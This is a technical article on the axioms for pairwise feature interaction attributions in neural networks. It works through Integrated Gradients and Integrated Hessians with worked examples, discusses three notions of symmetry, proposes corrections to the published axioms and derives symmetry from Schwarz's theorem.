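# Symmetry and other axioms for pairwise feature interaction attributions in neural networks

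## What pairwise interaction attributions measure

A pairwise interaction attribution is a set of numbers, one for each pair of input features, that measure how much the two features jointly contributed to a single prediction of a machine learning model. It extends feature attribution, an older tool in explainable AI that gives each feature its own number. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) proposed Integrated Hessians, a method for computing these interaction values for neural networks, and listed axioms they believed every interaction method should satisfy. One of these, interaction symmetry, requires the value for features i and j to equal the value for j and i. What this axiom requires in practice, and whether the requirement is substantive, depends on what the numbers are supposed to measure.

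### Attributions, baselines and Integrated Gradients

We treat the model as a function f that maps d features, x = (x_1, …, x_d), to one real number. The features might be pixels, words or the columns of a table. If the model has several outputs, as a classifier does, f is the output for the class of interest. An attribution is a list of numbers φ_1, …, φ_d, where φ_i measures how much feature i contributed to f(x).

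For a linear model, f(x) = β_1x_1 + … + β_dx_d, the uncontroversial attribution to feature i is β_i(x_i − x′_i), where x′ is a second input, the baseline, that stands for the absence of the features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that a baseline is needed because people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened had the cause been absent. They suggest a black image as the baseline for image networks and an all-zero vector in place of the words for text models. Others use the average input, or many baselines drawn from the training data.

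Neural networks aren't linear, so they have no fixed coefficient β_i. An obvious substitute is the gradient at x, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes, but it fails wherever the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is a common building block of networks. Between the baseline 0 and the input 2 the output rises from 0 to 1. But the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at the input is 0, and the only feature gets no credit for a change that it alone produced. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, uses the gradient along the whole straight line from baseline to input:

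φ_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The attribution to feature i is the average slope with respect to i along the straight line from the baseline to the input, multiplied by the change in i. In the ReLU example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. The feature changes by 2, so its attribution is 1.

The 1 is the whole change in the output because Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that the φ_i add up to f(x) − f(x′). An attribution of 0.3 therefore means 0.3 units of output relative to the baseline, and changing the baseline can change the attribution. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) compute Integrated Gradients for f = x_1x_2 at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets ½. With the baseline (1, 0), the attributions are (0, 1), since only x_2 changes.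 Both results are correct because they compare the input with different baselines.

### Interaction as departure from additivity

The product has the same attributions, (½, ½), as the function (x_1 + x_2)/2 at (1, 1) with a zero baseline. Yet in the sum each feature adds its half whatever the other's value, while in the product neither feature has any effect when the other is zero. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, give the example of a model that predicts bike rentals from the weather. If the model's sensitivity to wind speed changes with temperature, the contributions of the two are intertwined, but the attributions don't show this.

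Statisticians call this dependence an interaction. Friedman (2024), in *Function Trees*, defines it as follows: f has an interaction between x_i and x_j if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Without an interaction, f splits into two parts,

f(x) = g(all features except x_i) + h(all features except x_j).

Either part may use any of the remaining features, so x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 has no interaction between features 1 and 2, although both interact with feature 3. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) uses the same criterion of non-additivity, extends it to larger groups of features, and gives ReLU(x_1 + x_2) as an example of a function that cannot be split.

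Interaction in this sense is a property of the model. Butler and colleagues stress that it is unrelated to correlation between the inputs. Two features can be correlated in the data while the model simply adds their separate effects. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, warn that even a very accurate model can contain substantial interactions that the true relationship lacks. This can happen when some inputs are highly correlated, because the model can then approximate a curved dependence on one feature by combining it with another that nearly duplicates it.

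### The mixed difference and the mixed partial derivative

Two quantities measure the departure from additivity. The mixed difference compares four predictions, with all other features fixed:

f(x_i, x_j) − f(x_i, x′_j) − f(x′_i, x_j) + f(x′_i, x′_j)

The mixed difference for features i and j is the effect of switching i from baseline to input when j is present, minus the same effect when j is absent. It is symmetric because swapping i and j only reorders the two subtracted terms, in which exactly one of the features is present.

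The mixed partial derivative, ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j, is the rate at which the slope in one feature changes as the other feature changes. It is an off-diagonal entry of the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of f. Tsang and colleagues relate it to the mixed difference, whose four predictions sit at the corners of a rectangle. When the rectangle is small, the mixed difference divided by the product of the side lengths approximates the mixed partial derivative. The reader can compute both by hand for a sum and a product, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1).

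| | f = x_1 + x_2 | f = x_1x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| f(1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| f(1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| f(0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| f(0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed difference | 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |
| Slope in x_1 | 1 | x_2 |
| Mixed partial derivative | 0 | 1 |

For smooth functions, the mixed partial derivative and the mixed difference give the same test for additive separability. As Khoo, Low and Bressan (2023) explain in *A Comparative Evaluation of Additive Separability Tests for Physics-Informed Machine Learning*, a function is additively separable exactly when its mixed partial derivative is zero, and the finite counterpart is that its mixed difference is zero on every rectangle.

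A non-zero mixed difference proves an interaction, but a single zero doesn't rule one out. For ReLU(x_1 + x_2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the mixed difference is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, because the function is an ordinary sum on that square. With the same input and baseline (−1, −1), it is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2.

The derivative has the opposite limitation, since it describes one point rather than comparing two inputs. For x_1²x_2, the mixed partial derivative is 2x_1, which rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 2 at the input (1, 1). The mixed difference is 1, which is the average of 2x_1 over the unit square. To use derivatives to describe a prediction relative to a baseline, a method has to add them up over a region or along a path, and it is not obvious which region or path to choose.

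With more than two features, the mixed difference between a pair can depend on the values of the others, so a method must also choose which values to use. In x_1x_2x_3, the mixed difference between features 1 and 2 is 1 when x_3 = 1 and 0 when x_3 = 0. Tsang and colleagues call the setting of the remaining features the context. If each remaining feature can take its input or baseline value, the number of contexts doubles with every added feature, and a realistic model has too many to check.

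Interaction attributions explain a single prediction, whereas the older statistical literature mostly worked with whole data sets. Friedman and Popescu's test statistic, for instance, starts from the model's average joint dependence on two features and measures the fraction of its variance that the sum of the two separate dependences doesn't capture. It can show that a model combines wind speed and temperature somewhere in the data, but not how much the combination added to Tuesday's forecast, which is what an interaction attribution is meant to measure.

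### The XOR network

Janizek and colleagues motivate their method with a small network that represents XOR ("exclusive or") for two binary features. Its output is large when exactly one feature is on and close to zero otherwise. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both features zero attribution for the input (0, 0), which is the baseline itself, and also for the input (1, 1), where the two features' effects cancel.

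The polynomial x_1 + x_2 − 2x_1x_2 has the same values at the four corners and shows the cancellation clearly. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), its slope in either feature at (α, α) is 1 − 2α, which falls from 1 to −1 and averages 0. But its mixed difference is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

Any method that assigns one number per feature and satisfies completeness and symmetry gives the same answer as Integrated Gradients here. Completeness requires the two attributions to add up to f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 0. If the features play interchangeable roles, symmetry requires their attributions to be equal, so both must be zero. Avoiding this result while keeping both properties requires more than one number per feature.

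Integrated Hessians supplies a matrix. For the input (0, 0) all four entries are zero. For (1, 1) they are:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 5.48 | −5.48 |
| Feature B | −5.48 | 5.48 |

The diagonal entries, Γ_ii, are the main effects, which are what remains of each feature's attribution after subtracting its interactions with all other features. Here each feature by itself raises the output, and the combination lowers it by the same amount. Each row sums to its feature's Integrated Gradients attribution, 5.48 − 5.48 = 0, so the matrix is consistent with the earlier answer and adds detail to it. Butler and colleagues show that for a purely additive model, the off-diagonal entries of such a matrix are all zero and the main effects equal the attributions.

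The example also shows why the Hessian at the input can miss an interaction. Janizek and colleagues point out that the network's output is flat around all four possible inputs, so every second derivative there is zero. Integrated Hessians detects the interaction because it integrates along the path from the baseline to the input, where the second derivatives are not all zero.

### Ordered and unordered pairs

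The matrix above contains −5.48 twice, and papers differ in how they report this. Janizek and colleagues use ordered pairs. They read Γ_ij as the part of feature i's importance that the value of feature j explains, so Γ_ij and Γ_ji are separate entries. With two features and symmetric values, the change in output is

f(x) − f(x′) = Γ_11 + Γ_22 + 2Γ_12.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, instead give one value to each set {i, j} and write the Integrated Hessians formula with an explicit factor of 2. In their convention the XOR interaction at (1, 1) is −10.96, and the total is 5.48 + 5.48 − 10.96 = 0. The method and the network are the same, but a reader who takes one number from each paper will conclude that the results disagree by a factor of two. The safest check is to use completeness and see whether the reported values sum to f(x) − f(x′) with each pair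 counted once or twice.

Interaction symmetry is true by definition when each unordered pair has a single value. A method can violate it only in the ordered notation, where Γ_ij and Γ_ji can differ. Some researchers want them to differ. *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions* (2023) argues that interactions in many real applications are asymmetrical, and represents them as arrows in a directed graph. Adding Γ_ij and Γ_ji would erase that directional information, so Γ_ij below always refers to the ordered pair, and the value for the unordered pair is Γ_ij + Γ_ji.

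### What an axiom is in this literature

An axiom here is a property that someone requires of a method, rather than a starting assumption as it usually is in mathematics. Sundararajan and colleagues call axioms "desirable characteristics". They turned to axioms because they found no empirical evaluation that could show whether an odd-looking attribution was due to the model, the attribution method or the artificial inputs used in the test. Janizek and colleagues extend several axioms to pairs of features, including completeness, sensitivity, linearity and symmetry.

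Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that authors use axioms either to prove that only one method satisfies them or to show that a method has good properties. Uniqueness results hold only within a class of methods. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that integrate the gradient along a single path, only Integrated Gradients treats interchangeable features equally. If averages over several paths are allowed, the Shapley–Shubik method also does so, and it can give different attributions. For min(x_1, x_2) with a zero baseline and the input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns the entire change to x_1, while Shapley–Shubik assigns half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective. Janizek and colleagues use axioms for the second, more modest purpose. They show that Integrated Hessians satisfies their axioms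 but do not prove that it is the only method that does.

Many of these ideas come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint payoff among players, and from the related problem of sharing a project's cost among its participants. Integrated Gradients has the same formula as a cost-sharing rule that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974, and completeness began as the requirement that the shares add up to the total cost. *Measuring the interactions among variables of functions over the unit hypercube* (2009) interprets the mixed difference of a function of continuous variables as the analogue of the marginal interaction among players in a coalition.

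## The axioms and what each one rules out

Janizek and colleagues list seven properties that they think every interaction method should satisfy. They derive most of them from matching properties of Integrated Gradients, which is possible because of how they construct Γ. The attribution φ_i changes with the input, so it is itself a function of x, and Integrated Gradients can explain it like any other function. Γ_ij is the attribution to feature j when φ_i is the function under explanation:

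Γ_ij(x) = φ_j(φ_i)(x)

For f = x_1x_2 with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives φ_1 = φ_2 = x_1x_2/2. Applying it again halves these values, so all four entries of Γ equal x_1x_2/4, or ¼ at (1, 1). For f = x_1 + x_2, φ_1 = x_1, so Γ_11 = 1 and Γ_12 = 0 at (1, 1). The examples below also use a zero baseline and an input of ones unless stated otherwise.

One of the seven axioms, as published, does not hold even for Integrated Hessians. With that axiom corrected, a method can satisfy all seven without ever finding an interaction.

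### Completeness for the matrix and for each row

Interaction completeness requires all the entries, main effects included, to add up to the change in output:

Σ_i Σ_j Γ_ij = f(x) − f(x′)

Without completeness, Janizek and colleagues argue, nobody would know how to interpret the scale of the values. For single features, Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums. Its users need the numeric score, so an explanation should account for all of it.

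The Hessian at the input violates this axiom. For x_1x_2, its off-diagonal entries are both 1 and its diagonal entries are 0, so they add up to 2, but the output rises by only 1. The entries also depend on the units of measurement. For example, converting x_1 from metres to centimetres shrinks the mixed partial derivative by a factor of 100, although the prediction stays the same.

Self-completeness concerns a feature that interacts with nothing. Its main effect should equal its ordinary attribution:

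Γ_ii = φ_i if Γ_ij = 0 for every j ≠ i

Interaction completeness doesn't guarantee this. For 3x_1 + x_2, the attributions are 3 and 1. A rule that reports main effects of 2 and 2 and no interactions has the right total, 4, but is wrong about both features.

Both axioms follow from a property that Janizek and colleagues prove but don't list as an axiom, namely that each row sums to the feature's attribution:

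Σ_j Γ_ij = φ_i(x)

The proof applies the completeness of Integrated Gradients to φ_i. Row i adds up to φ_i(x) − φ_i(x′), and φ_i(x′) is zero because the input there equals the baseline. Adding the rows gives interaction completeness, and setting the off-diagonal entries of a row to zero gives self-completeness.

The row property is stronger than the two axioms together. For x_1x_2, the matrix with Γ_11 = ½, Γ_22 = 0 and Γ_12 = Γ_21 = ¼ satisfies both axioms. Its entries sum to 1, as required, and self-completeness doesn't constrain it because both features have a non-zero interaction. But its rows sum to ¾ and ¼, while the attributions are ½ and ½. Treating a row as a breakdown of one feature's attribution therefore requires the row property itself.

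### Interaction sensitivity

For single features, sensitivity covers the case in which the input and the baseline differ in one feature only. If the output differs too, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Janizek and colleagues extend this to two features. If only i and j differ from the baseline, and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then

Γ_ii + Γ_jj + 2Γ_ij = f(x) − f(x′)

and the other entries are zero. The idea is that nothing else changed, so nothing else can deserve credit. Their statement of the second condition, Γ_ℓk = 0 for ℓ, k ≠ i, j, is ambiguous, since it might cover only pairs in which both features stayed at the baseline. Their proof uses the stronger reading, in which one unchanged feature is enough to make the entry zero. The axiom needs this reading, because otherwise an interaction between i and some unchanged feature could absorb part of the change.

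Completeness doesn't imply sensitivity. For example, a rule that divides the change in output equally among all d² entries satisfies completeness. With three features and a change of 9, every entry is 1. If only the first two features differ from the baseline, their four entries sum to 4, and the remaining 5 goes to entries that involve the third feature, even though it equals its baseline value.

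The same gap exists in the literature on single features. Sundararajan and colleagues write that completeness implies sensitivity. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that this is not true of attribution methods in general. It is true of Integrated Gradients because the factor (x_i − x′_i) gives every unchanged feature zero. The implication can fail even for methods that integrate the gradient along a path, if the path doubles back. Suppose f = x_1x_2, the baseline is (0, 1) and the input is (1, 1), so that only x_1 changes. A path could first lower x_2 to 0, then raise x_1 to 1, then return x_2 to 1. The output rises only on the last stretch, where only x_2 is changing, so the method credits the entire change to x_2 and nothing to x_1.

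Sarpong and Commey derive sensitivity from completeness without requiring that unchanged features receive zero attribution. Completeness does imply sensitivity once this requirement is added, and their catalogue lists it as a separate axiom, missingness.

Integrated Hessians meets the condition, since each off-diagonal entry is a multiple of both (x_i − x′_i) and (x_j − x′_j), and the main effect of an unchanged feature is zero as well. Completeness then leaves four entries to account for the change:

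Γ_ii + Γ_jj + Γ_ij + Γ_ji = f(x) − f(x′)

Replacing Γ_ij + Γ_ji with 2Γ_ij assumes interaction symmetry. If a rule puts the whole effect of x_1x_2 into Γ_12 and leaves the other entries at zero, the entries sum to the correct total of 1, but the published formula gives 2 because it counts Γ_12 twice. The formula forces symmetry wherever it applies. Swapping i and j gives the same equation with 2Γ_ji in place of 2Γ_ij, so the two values must be equal. Directed interactions require the version with four separate terms.

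Interaction sensitivity doesn't require Γ_ij to be non-zero, despite its name. For x_1 + x_2 the equation is 1 + 1 + 2·0 = 2, and the zero is correct because the model has no interaction. The axiom also doesn't apply to inputs where f(x) = f(x′), so it excludes the XOR network at (1, 1), where only completeness constrains the values.

### Implementation invariance and linearity

Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function. Implementation invariance requires them to receive the same values:

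If f(x) = g(x) for all x, then Γ_ij(x; f) = Γ_ij(x; g)

Sundararajan and colleagues justify this by how networks are trained. If a network has more parameters than it needs, training can reach different parameter values that represent the same function, depending for instance on the random starting point. Credit for the output shouldn't depend on which of these values training reached. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that attributions might otherwise carry information about the architecture.

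Janizek and colleagues cite Neural Interaction Detection, a method from 2017, as violating the axiom because it uses the first-layer weights. Suppose a simplified rule defines the interaction value as the product of the two first-layer weights. ReLU(x_1 + x_2) and ½ReLU(2x_1 + 2x_2) are the same function, but the rule gives 1·1 = 1 for the first and 2·2 = 4 for the second.

Using a baseline and passing credit backwards through the network doesn't solve this. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods for single features, replace gradients with ratios of finite differences and combine them layer by layer. Gradients obey the chain rule, so the derivative of the output with respect to the input is the same whatever the intermediate layers are. Sundararajan and colleagues show that ratios of finite differences don't generally obey this rule, so the result can depend on those layers.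 Integrated Hessians uses only derivatives of f, so it satisfies the axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn build the requirement into their definition of a method by considering only those that depend on the function and not on its implementation.

Interaction linearity concerns weighted sums of models:

Γ_ij(x; af + bg) = aΓ_ij(x; f) + bΓ_ij(x; g)

Linearity makes ensembles easy to explain, because the interaction values for a weighted average of two networks are the same weighted average of each network's values. Integrated Hessians satisfies linearity because the Integrated Gradients attribution φ_i is linear in the network f, and the second application of Integrated Gradients is linear in φ_i.

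Linearity also allows attributions to be calculated one term at a time. For the polynomial version of XOR, x_1 + x_2 − 2x_1x_2, the two single-feature terms add 1 to each main effect. The product term adds −2 · ¼ = −½ to each of the four entries. The main effects are therefore ½ and the interactions −½, equal in size and opposite in sign, like the 5.48 and −5.48 that Janizek and colleagues report for their network.

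ArchDetect, the interaction detector that Tsang and colleagues proposed in 2020, is not linear. It divides the mixed difference by the two step sizes, squares the result and averages over two contexts. In one context all other features are at their input values, and in the other they are all at the baseline. With two features and steps of 1, this is the squared mixed difference. It gives 1 for x_1x_2, 4 for 2x_1x_2 and 1 for −x_1x_2, so doubling the model's output quadruples the value, and the sign is lost. The squared values can still rank pairs within one context by strength, but they can't serve as shares of a prediction.

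The axiom applies to sums of the output f represents. If an ensemble averages the scores of two classifiers and then converts the average into a probability, the interaction values for the ensemble's score are the average of the values for the two classifiers' scores. The values for its probability generally can't be computed by averaging in this way.

### Three properties called symmetry

Interaction symmetry requires two entries of the same matrix to be equal, Γ_ij = Γ_ji, for every model. Two other properties have similar names in the literature, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list all three as separate axioms.

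Symmetry preservation applies to two features only if swapping x_i and x_j never changes the model's output and the features have equal inputs and equal baselines. They should then receive matching values. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the logistic model Sigmoid(x_1 + x_2 + …). If x_1 and x_2 both go from a baseline of 0 to an input of 1, nothing in the model or the data distinguishes them.

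Relabelling symmetry requires that the names of the features make no difference. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state it for sets of features. For ordered pairs it becomes, for every permutation π of the features,

Γ_π(i)π(j)(πx, πx′; f∘π⁻¹) = Γ_ij(x, x′; f)

Here πx moves the value of feature i to position π(i), and f∘π⁻¹ is the same model adjusted to the new positions. Reordering the columns of a table and adjusting the model to match should move the attributions to the new positions without changing them. For x_1²x_2, Integrated Hessians gives main effects of 4/9 and 1/9 and interactions of 2/9. After renaming, the model is x_2²x_1, the main effects swap, and the interactions are still 2/9. The formula assumes that all features have the same range, so a value stays valid in any position.

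| Property | What must match | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction symmetry | Γ_ij and Γ_ji | Every model and input |
| Symmetry preservation | The values of features i and j | Only if i and j are interchangeable, with equal inputs and equal baselines |
| Relabelling symmetry | The values before and after renaming | Every model, compared with a renamed copy |

Relabelling symmetry implies symmetry preservation. If swapping i and j doesn't change the model, the input or the baseline, it can't change the values either. The reverse doesn't hold, because symmetry preservation doesn't constrain a model without interchangeable features.

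Neither property implies interaction symmetry. The rule Γ_ij = φ_i/d, which spreads each attribution evenly along its row, doesn't depend on the features' names and treats interchangeable features alike. But for 3x_1 + x_2 it gives Γ_12 = 1.5 and Γ_21 = 0.5. Interaction symmetry doesn't imply the other two properties. A rule could switch the features from baseline to input in numerical order, put each resulting change on the diagonal and fill the rest with zeros. For x_1x_2 this gives Γ_11 = 0 and Γ_22 = 1. The matrix is symmetric, but the two interchangeable features have different main effects.

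In an appendix, Janizek and colleagues confuse symmetry preservation with interaction symmetry. They credit the plain Hessian with "symmetry preservation due to Schwarz's theorem". By Schwarz's theorem, when the second partial derivatives are continuous, differentiating by x_i and then x_j gives the same result as the opposite order, which is interaction symmetry. The theorem doesn't concern whether a model uses two different features in the same way, so it can't establish symmetry preservation. The Hessian does treat interchangeable features alike, but because swapping two inputs of a symmetric function swaps its derivatives. The confusion matters when reading the comparison of methods in the same appendix, which has a column for symmetry preservation and none for interaction symmetry.

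### Correcting the symmetry-preservation axiom

In the published version, if i and j are interchangeable and have equal inputs and equal baselines, then

Γ_ki = Γ_kj for any feature k

Janizek and colleagues explain that two features which are functionally equivalent to a model must interact with the other features in the same way. The formula is stricter than this explanation because "any feature" includes i and j themselves. For x_1 + x_2, setting k = i = 1 and j = 2 requires Γ_11 = Γ_12. But Γ_11 = 1 and Γ_12 = 0, so Integrated Hessians violates the axiom even for this very simple model. The XOR matrix also conflicts with the axiom, because its first row contains 5.48 and −5.48 even though the network appears to treat A and B alike.

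The error is in the proof, which applies the symmetry preservation of Integrated Gradients to the function φ_k. This works only if φ_k stays the same when x_i and x_j are swapped, which is true when k is a third feature but generally not when k = i. For the sum, φ_1 = x_1, which becomes x_2 after the swap.

The version that holds is

Γ_ki = Γ_kj for every k outside {i, j}, and Γ_ii = Γ_jj

The original proof establishes the first part. For the second, swapping the two features turns φ_i into φ_j without changing the input or the baseline, so the main effects of i and j must be equal. The model x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 illustrates both parts. Features 1 and 2 are interchangeable, and adding the values for the two products gives Γ_31 = Γ_32 = ¼ and Γ_11 = Γ_22 = ¼. Γ_12 is 0, so the published version fails here too.

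It would be a mistake to keep the published version as a stricter requirement and look for a method that meets it, because any such method that also has the row property would report an interaction in a purely additive model. For x_1 + x_2, the row property requires Γ_11 + Γ_12 = 1 and the published axiom requires Γ_11 = Γ_12, so both entries would have to be ½.

Even in its correct form, symmetry preservation excludes less than the early literature suggested. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that the straight-line path was the only single path that satisfied their axioms, but Lundstrom and colleagues note that Lerma and Lucas (2021) found others that do and are easy to construct. For example, each feature can move at a speed that depends only on its own baseline and input values. Interchangeable features with equal values then move together and receive equal attributions, although the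 path can be curved. The axiom does rule out methods that favour a feature because of its position in the list.

### What interaction symmetry adds

Janizek and colleagues call interaction symmetry simple and say little about why it is desirable. Integrated Hessians satisfies it when the second partial derivatives are continuous. In practice, symmetry is mainly useful when combined with the row property.

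Row i shows how much of feature i's attribution each feature explains. Column i shows how much of every feature's attribution, including its own, feature i explains. The two generally differ. If the matrix is symmetric, row i and column i are the same, so the columns also sum to the Integrated Gradients values. A reader can then use either one without checking which index comes first in the software.

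Without symmetry, row and column sums can differ. For 3x_1 + x_2, the row-spreading rule gives rows that sum to 3 and 1, the correct attributions, but columns that each sum to 2. Someone who read the columns would conclude that the two features matter equally.

Any method can acquire interaction symmetry by averaging its matrix with the transpose, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged:

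Γ^sym_ij = (Γ_ij + Γ_ji)/2

Averaging preserves linearity and leaves the main effects and the value for each unordered pair unchanged, so the total stays the same. But the new sum of row i is the mean of the old row sum and the old column sum, so the rows still sum to the attributions only if the columns already did.

| 3x_1 + x_2, with attributions 3 and 1 | Γ_11 | Γ_12 | Γ_21 | Γ_22 | Row sums | Column sums |
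|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row-spreading rule | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| After averaging | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 and 1.5 | 2.5 and 1.5 |

Averaging can break self-completeness too. For x_1 − x_2 the attributions are 1 and −1, and the row-spreading rule gives the rows (½, ½) and (−½, −½). After averaging, the off-diagonal entries are zero, which is correct because the features don't interact, but the main effects are ½ and −½, half as large as they should be. A symmetric matrix is therefore weak evidence in favour of a method if the software averages before returning its results. A test for interaction symmetry should use the values before averaging, and a test of the averaged matrix should include the row sums.

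### Rules that satisfy all seven axioms

Suppose a rule puts the Integrated Gradients attributions on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Each row sums to that feature's attribution, which gives both forms of completeness. Unchanged features get zero, so interaction sensitivity holds. The rule satisfies implementation invariance and linearity because Integrated Gradients does. Its off-diagonal entries are all equal, and interchangeable features have equal main effects, so it also satisfies interaction symmetry and the corrected form of symmetry preservation. Yet its interaction terms are zero for every network, and for the XOR network at (1, 1) the entire matrix is zero.

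The seven axioms allow the opposite failure as well. Start from Integrated Hessians and take every pair of features that differ from the baseline. Subtract f(x) − f(x′) from both Γ_ij and Γ_ji, and add the same amount to Γ_ii and Γ_jj. The row sums and the symmetry of the matrix don't change, the adjustment is linear in f, and it treats interchangeable features alike. But for the model f = x_1, with a second feature that the model ignores, the result is

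| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Feature 2 | −1 | 1 |

The rows sum correctly to 1 and 0, and the matrix shows an interaction with a feature that has no effect on anything.

An eighth axiom, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call null feature, would exclude this second rule. It requires a value of zero for any group containing a feature on which the model doesn't depend. Sundararajan and colleagues have a version for single features. Janizek and colleagues don't extend it to pairs, although Integrated Hessians satisfies the pairwise version. The diagonal rule also satisfies null feature, so excluding it requires a rule about where the effect of a product such as x_1x_2 should go. The baseline test that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose is one such rule, but Integrated Hessians fails it because it assigns half of that product to the main effects.

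## Why continuous second derivatives make interactions symmetric

The definition Γ_ij = φ_j(φ_i) applies Integrated Gradients first for feature i and then for feature j. Γ_ji uses the opposite order, and it isn't obvious that the results agree. Butler and colleagues aptly compare this with differentiation, where the order doesn't matter if the second derivatives are continuous but can matter otherwise.

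Janizek and colleagues state that Integrated Hessians is symmetric because existing neural networks have continuous second partial derivatives. A function with continuous first and second partial derivatives is called a C² function. Whether a particular network is C² depends on its components. It is a theorem that C² implies symmetry, and the proof uses continuity twice.

### Deriving the formula

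Let Δ = x − x′ be the change from baseline to input, so Δ_i is the change in feature i. Let ∂_i f be the partial derivative of f with respect to x_i, and let ∂_j∂_i f be the result of differentiating f first by x_i and then by x_j.

Applying Integrated Gradients to the function φ_i gives

Γ_ij(x) = Δ_j ∫₀¹ ∂_jφ_i(x′ + βΔ) dβ

The next step is to find ∂_jφ_i. At a general point z, the attribution to feature i is

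φ_i(z) = (z_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂_i f(x′ + α(z − x′)) dα

If j ≠ i, the factor in front doesn't contain z_j, so only the integral needs differentiating. Moving the derivative inside the integral gives

∂_jφ_i(z) = (z_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ α ∂_j∂_i f(x′ + α(z − x′)) dα

The extra α comes from the chain rule. If z_j increases by a small amount, the point a fraction α of the way from x′ to z moves by α times that amount.

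Moving the derivative inside the integral is the first step that requires continuity. Janizek and colleagues list the conditions under which the Leibniz integral rule allows this: ∂_i f and its derivative with respect to x_j must be continuous over the region of integration, and the limits of integration must not depend on x. The limits are always 0 and 1, so only continuity remains to be checked. The step can fail at a kink, where the gradient jumps.

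The last step is to set z = x′ + βΔ. Then z_i − x′_i = βΔ_i, and the point inside the integral becomes x′ + αβΔ. For i ≠ j,

Γ_ij(x) = Δ_iΔ_j ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂_j∂_i f(x′ + αβΔ) dα dβ

For i = j, the factor (z_i − x′_i) also changes with z_i. The product rule therefore adds a term with a first derivative:

Γ_ii(x) = Δ_i ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂_i f(x′ + αβΔ) dα dβ + Δ_i² ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂_i∂_i f(x′ + αβΔ) dα dβ

The published derivation of these formulas has two misprints. In the line before the final off-diagonal formula, two minus signs in front of β should be plus signs. The second term of the diagonal formula has ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j instead of ∂²f/∂x_i². Lundstrom and Razaviyayn print the diagonal formula correctly.

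Janizek and colleagues also state their key insight a little too broadly when they write that the Integrated Gradients value of a differentiable model is itself a differentiable function. For example, f = ½ max(0, x_1 + x_2)² is differentiable everywhere, but with a zero baseline its first attribution, φ_1 = ½ x_1 max(0, x_1 + x_2), has a kink along the line x_1 + x_2 = 0. The continuity conditions in their appendix exclude such cases.

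Swapping i and j in the off-diagonal formula changes only the order of differentiation. The product Δ_iΔ_j, the weight αβ and the path all stay the same, so

Γ_ij − Γ_ji = Δ_iΔ_j ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ (∂_j∂_i f − ∂_i∂_j f)(x′ + αβΔ) dα dβ

Integrated Hessians is therefore symmetric whenever the two mixed partial derivatives agree along the path from baseline to input. Schwarz's theorem ensures that they do, again because the second derivatives are continuous.

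For f = x_1x_2 at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the formulas give ¼ for all four entries, the same as applying Integrated Gradients twice. Both mixed partial derivatives are 1, and the double integral of αβ is ½ · ½ = ¼, so Γ_12 = Γ_21 = ¼. For the main effect of feature 1, ∂_1∂_1 f is zero, so only the first term remains. On the path, ∂_1 f = x_2 = αβ, so that term is also ¼. The same calculation gives Γ_22 = ¼.

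### Schwarz's theorem

A short proof that ∂_2∂_1 f = ∂_1∂_2 f for continuous second derivatives uses the mixed difference. Hold all features except 1 and 2 fixed, and take a small rectangle with one corner at (a, b) and sides h and k. The mixed difference over the rectangle is

D = f(a + h, b + k) − f(a + h, b) − f(a, b + k) + f(a, b)

One way to calculate D is to follow the change in x_1 along the top and bottom edges and subtract:

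D = ∫ₐ^(a+h) [∂_1 f(u, b + k) − ∂_1 f(u, b)] du = ∫ₐ^(a+h) ∫_b^(b+k) ∂_2∂_1 f(u, v) dv du

The other way is to follow the change in x_2 along the left and right edges:

D = ∫_b^(b+k) ∫ₐ^(a+h) ∂_1∂_2 f(u, v) du dv

So D/(hk) is the average of ∂_2∂_1 f over the rectangle, and also the average of ∂_1∂_2 f. Because both derivatives are continuous, each average approaches the value of its derivative at (a, b) as the rectangle shrinks to that point. Both values are limits of the same quantity, so they are equal.

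For continuous second derivatives, the symmetry of the mixed difference therefore carries over to the mixed partial derivatives and then to Integrated Hessians.

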